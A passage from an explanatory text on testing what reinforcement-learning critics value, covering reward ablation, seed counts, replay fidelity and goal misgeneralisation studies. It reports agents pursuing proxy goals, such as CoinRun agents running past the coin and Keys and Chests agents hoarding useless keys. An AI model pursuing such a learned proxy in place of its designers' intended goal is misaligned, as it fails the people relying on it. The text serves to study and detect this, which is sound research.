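The researcher has to compare the two agents on states that both have learned about. In the earlier problem with two rewards behind a door, an agent retrained without one of those rewards stays outside, so its critic learns little about the rooms behind the door. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, let one agent act, check at each state what the other would have done, and then swap the roles. This finds states that each agent reaches, and the researcher can keep those that both reach often. With language models, only the prompt is certain to be shared, because the responses soon diverge.

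The values must also be on the same reward scale. Amitai and Amir warn that different agents' values may not be, and they rescale each agent's values using that agent's lowest and highest values. This works for ranking states but can erase the ablation difference, as in the driving example. The training code in the lava study normalised rewards, so a researcher would instead have to convert each critic's outputs back to raw units.

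Removing a term can also leave the remaining reward too weak. The five tool-use terms add up to at most 1.3, or 1.1 without the tool-name reward, so an entropy bonus of fixed size would have more influence relative to the reward. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) handled a similar problem, which arose when replacing one kind of penalty with another, by resetting the coefficient for each variant to keep the average penalty the same.

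Settings that suit the full reward may not suit the reduced one, so each variant needs its own tuning. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) gives an example, although its ablations change parts of the learning algorithm and not the reward. The paper first changed one part at a time with the other settings fixed. It then retuned four of the variants, using four seeds to choose the settings and five new ones to test them, so that a lucky seed in the first group couldn't inflate the test results. In a wider search, some choices that had looked worse were competitive under other settings.

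*Synthesize and Reward* tuned the learning rate for each model but not for each variant. The choice matters, because the rate used for Qwen3-4B made two other models much worse. The validity reward, for example, may be necessary in general or only at that rate.

Finally, the researcher needs rollouts from both agents, because the two critics' errors may not cancel. If an agent never gets any reward, its value is always 0, which is easy to learn, so its critic may be almost perfect while the original agent's critic has large errors. In the lava study, a shaped agent's critic must also predict the shaping reward, which depends on the agent's position on the whole map, but its input includes only the nearby cells.

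Logging the removed reward in the retrained agent's rollouts, even though it no longer counts, can reveal that the original agent failed to learn. A shaped agent that stays near the start until time runs out collects about 0.96, all from shaping. If the retrained agent reaches the goal in 20 steps, its value is 0.78, so the ablation difference is only 0.18. But the log shows that the retrained agent would also have collected 1 from shaping, for a total of 1.78 under the full reward, compared with the original agent's 0.96.

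## How many rollouts and how many retrained agents are enough

Both tests compare averages, which can be inaccurate when the sample is small. A researcher can run a trained agent more often or train more agents, but extra runs of one agent can't make up for training too few agents.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the randomness comes from the environment, which may place coins differently each time or let a wheel slip. The policy adds more when it samples its actions. Another source is the training seed, which usually sets the network's starting weights, the order of the training data and the random actions the agent tries while it learns.

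Each rollout draws afresh from the environment and the policy, so averaging many rollouts removes both kinds of noise for one agent. The average still says nothing about how other agents from the same recipe would have turned out. Suppose the returns from a state have a standard deviation of 5 within one agent, and the true values have a standard deviation of 2 across agents. With S agents and N rollouts from each, the variance of the overall average is

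2²/S + 5²/(S × N).

For ten agents, this is 2.9 with one rollout each, 0.5 with 25 and 0.401 with 2,500. Only training more agents can bring it below 0.4.

A random seed controls different things in different code. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train models to find things on a computer screen. Its seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, their order, and the sampling of responses. All three runs started from identical weights and testing involved no randomness, so the spread in their scores, 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points depending on the test, came entirely from training.

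Every test on a physical robot is noisy too. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm policies learned from human demonstrations, and the same trained policy got different scores when it was tested again. For one type of policy, the scores from four seeds differed no more than chance would explain. For another type, the arm reached a ball in 7 of 10 episodes with one seed and in 2 of 20 with another.

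### Rollouts for one agent

The standard error of an average over N rollouts, its typical distance from the true value, is the standard deviation divided by √N. With a standard deviation of 5, a standard error of 0.1 takes (5/0.1)² = 2,500 rollouts per state, and 0.05 takes 10,000. At the same standard deviation, VinePPO's 256 continuations would give a standard error of 0.31, and Kubo and colleagues' 2,048 runs would give 0.11.

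Rare, large rewards need many more rollouts. Suppose a source gives a reward of 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. Its collected share is 1 and its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 9.95, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 9,900 rollouts. If it gives 1,000 in 0.1% of runs, the share is still 1 but the number of rollouts rises to about 100,000. With only 256 rollouts, there is a 77% chance of seeing no 1,000-point reward. The estimated share and its estimated standard error would then both be 0, with no sign that a reward was missed. A small sample can miss a rare crash penalty in the same way.

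The number of rollouts also grows with the number of states. Testing 100 states with 2,500 rollouts each takes 250,000 rollouts. Even if the critic were perfect in all 100 states, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about five residuals. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 states, a residual then has to be at least 3.48 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

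### Agents for one comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an ablation difference of δ when values vary across seeds with standard deviation σ. With n agents trained on each version of the reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

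n = 15.7σ²/δ².

For δ = 1 and σ = 2, this is 62.8, so the researcher needs 63 agents trained with the full reward and 63 trained without the source. Testing each of five sources takes 6 × 63 = 378 training runs, because there are five reduced versions of the reward plus the full one. Every comparison uses the full-reward agents, so training more of them allows fewer agents for each reduced version. With 102 full-reward agents and 46 for each reduced version, the precision is about the same and the total falls to 332.

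Removing reward A caused a difference of 1 in the earlier problem with two substitute rewards. With five seeds per version, the smallest detectable difference under the formula is about 3.5. In practice it is closer to 4, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs.

Testing more states doesn't in itself require more agents, since the same agents supply a value for each state. But 20 states and five sources make 100 tests, and correcting for that many with the Bonferroni method raises the requirement to 150 agents per version, or 900 runs. This is somewhat more than necessary if agents with a high value in one state tend to have high values in the others, because the tests are then partly redundant.

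The formula also assumes that values vary equally with and without the source. This can be wrong when removing the source stops some agents from learning, as in the lava study, where the values without shaping would be more spread out. *PRIOR* (2026) found a similar difference in spread when it trained a vision-language model from two starting points, with three seeds each. The average accuracies were 69.6% and 67.5%, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test for such cases because it doesn't assume equal spreads. By this test, the 2.1-point gap falls just short of significance at the 5% level, even though the same starting point led in all three runs.

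Choosing the number of agents from a pilot of three runs is risky. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation σ runs from about half the measured standard deviation to about six times it. Since the number of agents needed depends on σ², it could be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times the estimate.

### How five seeds misled researchers

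In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO to train ten agents to make a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed enough to look like results from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). But there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will look far apart by luck. The experiment shows that an average over five seeds can be misleading, but not how often this happens.

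Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on the same robot, with five seeds each. They got a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% confidence interval of 259 to 1,564 points for the difference. Both tests indicated a real difference, but the two algorithms in fact performed equally well.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. It took 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty in the median score across games to become acceptably small.

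Few groups can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval and not just a single number. Their method, the bootstrap, draws runs at random from the available ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. With only three runs, the intervals were too narrow.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and varies less than the median. It is better suited to comparing algorithms than to ablation retraining. If one agent in ten never learns once a reward is removed, the interquartile mean leaves that agent out, even though its failure is part of the effect of removing the reward.

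The number of runs needed also depends on the type of interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a comparison that needed 30 runs with a bootstrap interval and as many as 1,000 with an interval that assumes less about the distribution of results.

### Seed variance in recent work

Few studies have measured how much learned values vary between seeds. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) did so in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for algorithms such as soft actor-critic that train two critics in each run. Early disagreement between the two critics in one run was correlated with disagreement between critics from separate runs. A single run could therefore give a rough warning of where values will vary most between seeds. However, the two critics learn from the same experience, so they may disagree less than critics from separate runs.

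Hussing and colleagues also developed a method that strengthens the entropy bonus in states where the critics disagree. It roughly halved the variance of returns between runs. If the variance of values fell as much, 32 agents per version would be enough instead of 63. But changing the bonus also changes the total reward the agents learn from.

In small environments, results can vary widely between seeds. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained with the same recipe on an 8 × 8 goal-reaching task had test success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1, with no discounting, the agents' true values would differ by up to about 0.41 because of the seed alone.

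For language models, the evidence is mixed and comes from test scores rather than values. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One model was rewarded only for correct decisions, and the other also received a bonus when the decision depended on its reasoning. They scored 0.520 and 0.549, respectively, compared with 0.536 before training. Retraining with one of these rewards and different seeds produced differences just as large, so the higher score from one run with the bonus doesn't show that the bonus helped.

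*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that seed variance in fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model exceeded the effect of every change it tested. It estimated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. These estimates fit the formula, in which halving the effect quadruples the number of agents needed. At 80% power and a 5% significance level, both imply a standard deviation of about 5 points.

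Other training runs were much more stable. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of a PPO variant averaged between 50.4% and 51.2% over six sets of mathematics problems. On one of the six, the AIME 2024 competition, the same runs scored between 25.2% and 27.5%. A critic's value for a single state is more like the score on one test than the average of six, so a stable average isn't enough to justify using few seeds.

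### Giving both versions the same seeds

A researcher can sometimes save runs by training the full-reward and reduced-reward agents in pairs that share a seed, then averaging the differences within pairs. If a lucky seed helps both agents, the luck cancels. *FlowCred* (2026) states the general result for comparisons of this kind. With M pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)/M,

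where σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is positive if both members of a pair tend to do well or badly together. When both versions have the same standard deviation σ and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is 15.7σ²(1 − ρ)/δ². The earlier requirement of 63 agents per version falls to 32 at ρ = 0.5 and to 7 at ρ = 0.9, plus a few more to allow for estimating the spread from so few pairs. At ρ = 0 pairing saves nothing, and at ρ = −0.5 the requirement rises to 95.

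Pairing runs by seed worked well in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). Two methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the same three seeds, and one beat the other by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of those differences is 0.17. With unrelated seeds, it would have been about 0.76, judging by how much each method's scores varied across seeds.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compared two training methods on three shared seeds, and pairing the runs by seed helped on one measure but not on the other. For the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference between methods from 3.9 to 1.1 points. For accuracy in a single attempt, pairing raises it from 0.61 to 0.78 points, and the better method changed from seed to seed. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation well,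 but these results show that sharing a seed is not guaranteed to help.

Pairing fails when the two runs stop having much in common. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the program may use those numbers differently in each run. Once removing the reward changes an update, the agents act differently and their episodes end at different times. The thousandth random number may then place a coin in one run and choose an action in the other. Using separate random sequences for starting weights, environment layouts and actions keeps more of the randomness the same, because episode 500 can have the same layout in both runs. The agents' experience will still differ if only one of them opens a door and explores the rooms behind it. Even the same seed and reward may not reproduce a run exactly, as Agarwal and colleagues note, because some GPU calculations vary from run to run.

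*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found that sharing seeds narrowed the uncertainty when paired results were positively correlated, and made no difference when they were unrelated. It tested this in only one simulated economy. Researchers can check the correlation in a pilot and, if it is weak, plan for as many runs as they would need without shared seeds.

### What the runs cost

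Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, estimated the computing time needed for rollouts of language-model agents that repair a small emulated computer network, typing one command per turn. The value of a state was the agent's chance of getting the network working in its remaining turns. Running four continuations from each of 28,630 recorded turns would have required 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. Continuations from early turns took the longest because more of the episode remained. One GPU could run 618 continuations an hour from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three.

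Even with that much compute, the estimates would be rough, because the standard error of a success rate from four continuations can be as high as 0.25. Using 256 continuations, as VinePPO did, would take 64 times as much compute, or 384,000 GPU-hours.

Labarta and colleagues instead built an exact model of the network, which counts the remaining repairs without running the agent, whereas rollouts estimate a state's value under the agent's policy. In a trial of the rollout method on 102 commands, all 19 that made the network worse scored zero, apparently because the agent was already almost certain to fail. More rollouts would probably not have changed those scores, because the value could hardly get any lower.

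Retraining can take even more compute. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of over 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, or roughly four days per run. At that rate, the 378 runs in the example above would have taken about 1,500 GPU-days (36,000 GPU-hours) for a single game on the hardware of the time.

### Whether the reset restores the same state

Rollouts from a chosen state are useful only if the reset restores that state. In the network study, each continuation began by rebuilding the network, injecting the same faults and replaying the agent's commands. Labarta and colleagues noticed that the benchmark sometimes failed to inject its faults, so a rebuilt network could differ from the recorded one.

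*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three operations that researchers may treat as the same: feeding a language model its earlier text again, restoring the model's internal state, and restoring the outside environment. If an agent has deleted a file, feeding it the transcript doesn't bring the file back.

Even with no outside environment, feeding the text back into a language model is slightly inexact. The model stores intermediate results as it generates text. When the same text is fed back in, the hardware groups the calculations differently, so rounding changes the last digits of those results. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges.

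Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model had been nearly undecided, he ran four continuations from its actual choice and four from the runner-up, and took the difference in success rates. He did this twice from the stored internal state and once from the text alone, with the same random seeds each time. In the main experiment, the two passes from the stored state disagreed in 15.1% of cases on whether the difference was positive, negative or zero. This is the replica noise floor, the disagreement between identical passes. Feeding the text in again raised the disagreement to 33.8%, so it accounts for only the extra 18.7 points. All three passes matched exactly when he used GPU routines whose results don't depend on how the calculations are grouped.

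The errors from re-feeding averaged about zero, so they should have little effect on a tally over hundreds of continuations. They matter more when a researcher uses a few continuations to pick out important states. Matteson selected tokens where the difference was at least 0.5. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the tokens selected in the two identical passes overlapped by 0.84, but those selected from the stored state and from the re-fed text overlapped by only 0.68.

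Zhang recommends measuring a replica noise floor in any study that resumes agents. For rollout accounting, the researcher can run the tally twice from the same saved state. If each total has a standard error of 0.1, the two totals should typically differ by about 0.14, and a much larger gap suggests that the reset doesn't restore the same state each time. A reset that always loses the same thing, such as a velocity, would pass this check. To catch that error, the researcher has to resume a recorded run with its original random numbers and see whether it matches the recording step by step.

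## CoinRun and Keys and Chests: when the critic responds to something other than the reward

Rollout accounting and ablation retraining both divide a state's value by reward source, but the critic calculates its estimate from what it observes. It can come to rely on something that merely appears alongside the reward in training, as the soccer critic might respond to a mark on the pitch. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case in a video game called CoinRun.

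### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels, for 200 million steps per agent. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

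The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, but in the training levels, running to the right-hand end earned just as much as looking for the coin, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from the reward.

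### What raised the critic's output

The policy controls the agent's behavior, so the agent running past the coin doesn't show what the critic has learned. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

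The critic's value should rise somewhat towards the end, because the reward is closer. But the discount was 0.999, and in one episode plotted in the paper, the agent reached the wall after about 35 steps. Discounting alone would make the value at the start only about 3% lower than at the wall. The rest of the rise must reflect the risk of dying or getting stuck on the way, or an error in the critic.

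The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They are weaker evidence than the comparison of images because the direction of the effect was often hard to interpret. For example, saws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the value. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of each effect, and they note that the maps don't rule out the coin mattering somewhat.

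The policy and the critic had also learned different substitutes for the coin. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, and kept moving right. In the plotted episode, the critic's output peaked just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues reason that a policy consistent with this critic would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. However, a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, and no training level had anything beyond the wall, so the disagreement is not very surprising. It does mean that an agent's behavior is an unreliable guide to what its critic values.

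### Applying both tests to the training levels

The paper doesn't apply rollout accounting or ablation retraining to CoinRun, so the following example is hypothetical. If the agent always reaches the coin in 20 steps from a given state, that state's true value is 10 × 0.999¹⁹ = 9.81. All the reward in every rollout comes from the coin, so the coin's collected share is 9.81. The ablation difference is also 9.81, because the state's value would be 0 for an agent retrained without the coin reward.

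Both tests correctly identify the coin's reward as the origin of the value. Neither can show that the critic responds to the wall, because the wall isn't a reward source. In the training levels, the coin and the wall are always together, so a critic that responds to the coin could give exactly the same outputs as one that responds to the wall. The tally would be the same for both critics, with a residual of zero. Retraining doesn't help either, since it removes the reward that both of them learned from. (Whether a retrained agent can explain an existing one at all is a wider question.)

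### Moving the coin

Rollouts can expose the error if the researcher runs them on levels where the coin has moved. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

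Suppose the critic outputs 9.5 at the start of these levels, as it might in training. With a reward of 10 and no discounting, the true value averages 5.9, so the average residual is 3.6. For the agent stuck at the wall, the true value is close to 0 and the critic's output may be close to 10. A handful of rollouts would be enough to detect a residual that large.

A large residual still doesn't show which feature caused the error. For example, one critic might respond only to the coin and another only to the wall. The agent always runs right. From the middle of a training level it dies in 20% of runs, so the undiscounted value there is 8.

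| Position | True value | Critic that responds to the coin | Critic that responds to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, in the middle | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Training level, beside the coin and the wall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Altered level, at the wall, with the coin out of sight behind | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Altered level, in the middle, with a coin in view that the agent will run past | 0 | 10 | 8 |

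Both critics are perfect on the training levels, and both have an average residual of 9 in the two altered positions. The critic that responds to the coin does no better because the true value depends on the policy, and this policy ignores coins. In the third row, this critic outputs 8 because in training, having no coin in view always meant that the coin was still ahead.

Editing an image can distinguish the two critics. Adding a coin to a picture from the middle of a level raises the first critic's output from 8 to 10 but leaves the second's at 8. This test shows what a critic responds to, and rollouts can then show whether that response is correct for the current policy. With either method, the researcher first has to guess which feature to change. Testing on levels with a new background but the coin in its usual place, for example, would not have revealed that the second critic doesn't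 respond to the coin.

### Surplus keys

In Keys and Chests, another game from the study by Langosco and colleagues, the agent explores a maze, collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it is already carrying.

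For this game, the paper reports the agents' behavior and the reward they earned but no critic outputs, so it is unknown whether the critic overvalued surplus keys. A second thought experiment shows what could be learned from rollouts.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses its own version of the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Suppose each chest gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the agent always opens as many chests as it can. The true value is then the smaller of the number of unused keys and the number of closed chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the number of unused keys is always smaller, so a critic that counts unused keys is exactly right.

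| Test level with 10 keys and 3 chests | Unused keys | Closed chests | True value | Output of the key-counting critic | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| After two chests | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| After three chests, if the level continues | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The residual is always 7, one for each surplus key. The state in the last row can't lead to any more reward, but the critic still values it at 7. On the training levels, both tests would attribute the whole value to the chests and would not reveal that the critic was counting keys.

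The critic may instead have learned the correct rule while only the policy learned to collect too many keys, since the two had learned different things in CoinRun. The residual would then be zero if the agent eventually opened every chest, but even this critic would have a residual of 1 if the agent chased the pictures of keys and never opened the last chest. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by adding a surplus key to a state and checking whether the critic's output rises.

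### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger proportions reduced this further. The researchers measured only the agents' behavior, so we don't know whether the critics also began to respond to the coin.

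The size of the effect is surprising, because an agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward when the coin moves in only 2% of levels. If the agent still hit the coin by accident in 59% of those levels, it would lose 0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08 points per level on average, less than it would lose by dying in 1% of all levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with the wrong goal can still be close to optimal when levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. Their theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

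In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments, the necessary proportion of levels that separate the two goals depended on the game. Agents needed about 10% in Keys and Chests and in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. When the cheese was usually on a dish instead, about 1% was enough. They also tried training more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, this worked even when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. These experiments, too, measured reward rather than critic outputs.

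Small changes in the reward's position during training can also be enough to teach agents to find it elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner, and agents kept relying on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

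Greater variety wouldn't change the verdict of either test on the training levels, because the coin would still be the only source of reward.

The training seed may also matter. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained in the same way with different seeds can perform equally well in training but generalise differently. If critics vary in the same way, the results of an image test on one critic may not apply to another, and averaging over seeds could hide the features that any single critic uses.

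### Accurate values from irrelevant features

A critic can also give accurate values by relying on features that have nothing to do with the reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of a game called Ninja. Their opening images show the same arrangement of objects and differ only in background and wall colours. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.999, the true values at the start are 9.77 and 9.52. The critic gave the shorter level a higher value, even though nothing relevant in the opening images shows which level is shorter.

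The agent had trained on only 200 levels, so its critic could learn which backgrounds went with short levels. During one level, the critic's output rose almost in a straight line, as if it were tracking the number of steps left. The critic of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern.

On the training levels, rollouts might show almost no residual for the first critic. If a researcher gave the short level the long level's background, the true value would stay at 9.77, but the critic's output might fall to 9.52, a residual of −0.25. Raileanu and Fergus also found that agents trained on more levels had larger critic errors at the end of training but did better on new levels. A small residual on training levels can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

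*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same kind of memorisation in CoinRun. The value estimate of an agent trained on only 100 levels rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects. Two such agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

Hilton and colleagues trained their main agent on a much wider variety of levels, and its critic did seem to respond to coins. They traced the critic's output back to a hidden layer and found a feature that detected coins and raised the value. At one point, the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

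This doesn't necessarily conflict with Langosco and colleagues' result. Hilton and colleagues used an older version of the game and trained for about ten times as many steps. They also studied ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end. Even the yellow-brown shape happened to be next to a wall. A critic that responds to a coin only when it is beside a wall would fit both the attribution and the mistake.

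Hilton and colleagues tested some of the other features by editing the network's weights. When they removed the feature for saws, the share of levels in which the agent died on a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. These tests measure the agent's behavior, not its value estimates, but they show that the feature affects that behavior, which an attribution map alone can't show.

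### Editing one item at a time

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a critic by changing one part of a state and reading the critic's new output. Their PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The agent also gets 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses.

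The critic's output started high and fell almost to zero as the agent completed achievements, which is correct because few rewards remained. But the agent has no memory, so the critic had to infer the agent's progress from the current observation. Naderi and colleagues suspected the critic was using the inventory, the list of tools and materials the agent carries. They took an early and a late state from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped the inventories. In 89% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's output in both states. Random outputs would pass this test 25% of the time.

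In normal play, the inventory is a useful clue to which rewards the agent has already received, but it isn't a record of them. If a researcher took a late state and emptied the inventory without changing the game's record of achievements, the agent would have to make its tools again without being rewarded for them. We therefore wouldn't expect the true value to rise. The critic's output usually would rise, and rollouts from the edited state would show the error as a positive residual. Naderi and colleagues compared the critic's outputs with the order they expected from the game's rules, not with rollouts.

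The critic had also learned more specific rules, such as that an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond and made three altered versions of each, one without the diamond, one without the pickaxe and one without either. The critic gave its highest value to the state with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random outputs. It wasn't just responding to the sight of a diamond, or treating the pickaxe as another sign that few rewards remained. One weakness of the test is that the researchers replaced each diamond they removed with stone, which the agent can also mine.

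Similar tests gave the expected order in 87.7% of cases for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and in 99.3% for a plant that the agent can eat only when it is ripe. But for ordinary stone, which requires a wood pickaxe, the critic typically gave a lower value to states with the pickaxe than to states without it. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's strong response to the inventory. All the results come from one training seed, so a critic trained with a different seed might respond differently.

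The same agent shows why reward sources still matter. It died by walking into lava in 69% of episodes, and the critic's output was negative in 72% of the states just before this. The agent is penalized for losing health, but lava ends the episode without a penalty. The agent was almost always short of food, water or energy then, so a negative value may have been accurate. Researchers could check this by running rollouts from slightly earlier states and tallying the health penalties separately. When the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. They also changed the learning-rate schedule and used one seed per version, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

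### Words that signal success

Critics used to train language models can also respond to the wrong features. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to use a PPO critic's output as a measure of confidence in each step of an answer. In preliminary experiments, the output didn't fall at the step where the model made an error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the text confirmed a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The paper illustrates this with only two examples.

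It attributes the problem to the critic being trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct, rather than whether the current step is. That can't be the whole explanation, because if an error makes a correct answer less likely, the true value falls at the error itself, as it did by 0.6 in the earlier mathematics example when the model set out to calculate f(4). A critic whose value drops only at the later contradiction may be responding to wording that usually accompanies success or failure.

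*Bringing Value Models Back* suggests one reason a critic might depend on such clues. An ordinary critic reads the text and outputs a number in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, but some value functions may need more steps of calculation than that allows. A researcher could test whether a particular critic depends on wording by rephrasing a step without changing its mathematics. Continuations from both versions should succeed about equally often, so a large change in the critic's output would suggest that it was responding to the wording.

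## Whether retraining explains the original model or only its training data

Suppose a critic outputs 12 in some state, and critics trained without the coin reward output 5 there on average. The ablation difference is 7, but the 5 comes from networks with different weights, which may respond to different features and belong to agents that behave differently. The objection is that the 7 measures how removing the coin reward changes the result of training, not how the original network calculated 12. Any other network that outputs 12 in that state would get the same difference, however it calculated that value. In practice, the 12 is also an average over critics trained with different random seeds, which may not include the network the researcher wants to explain.

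*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for training examples. Retraining without an example measures how sensitive the training algorithm is to that example, while tracing the example's effect through saved checkpoints describes one training run. A researcher who wants to learn about the finished model has to start from that model.

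Several studies have compared retraining a model with intervening on a fixed one. They removed inputs rather than rewards, but they show how much the results of the two methods can differ.

### Deleting pixels from photographs

One way to check a saliency map for an image classifier is to delete the pixels the map marks as most important and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier never trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy might fall even if those pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. This test deletes the pixels marked as most important from every training and test image, then trains new classifiers on what is left.

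To show why retraining matters, they replaced randomly chosen pixels with the average colour. Their classifier normally recognised 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. The original network therefore can't reliably classify such images, even though the remaining pixels contain most of the information needed. Neither result shows which pixels the original network used.

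Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate isn't the one that produced the saliency map. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

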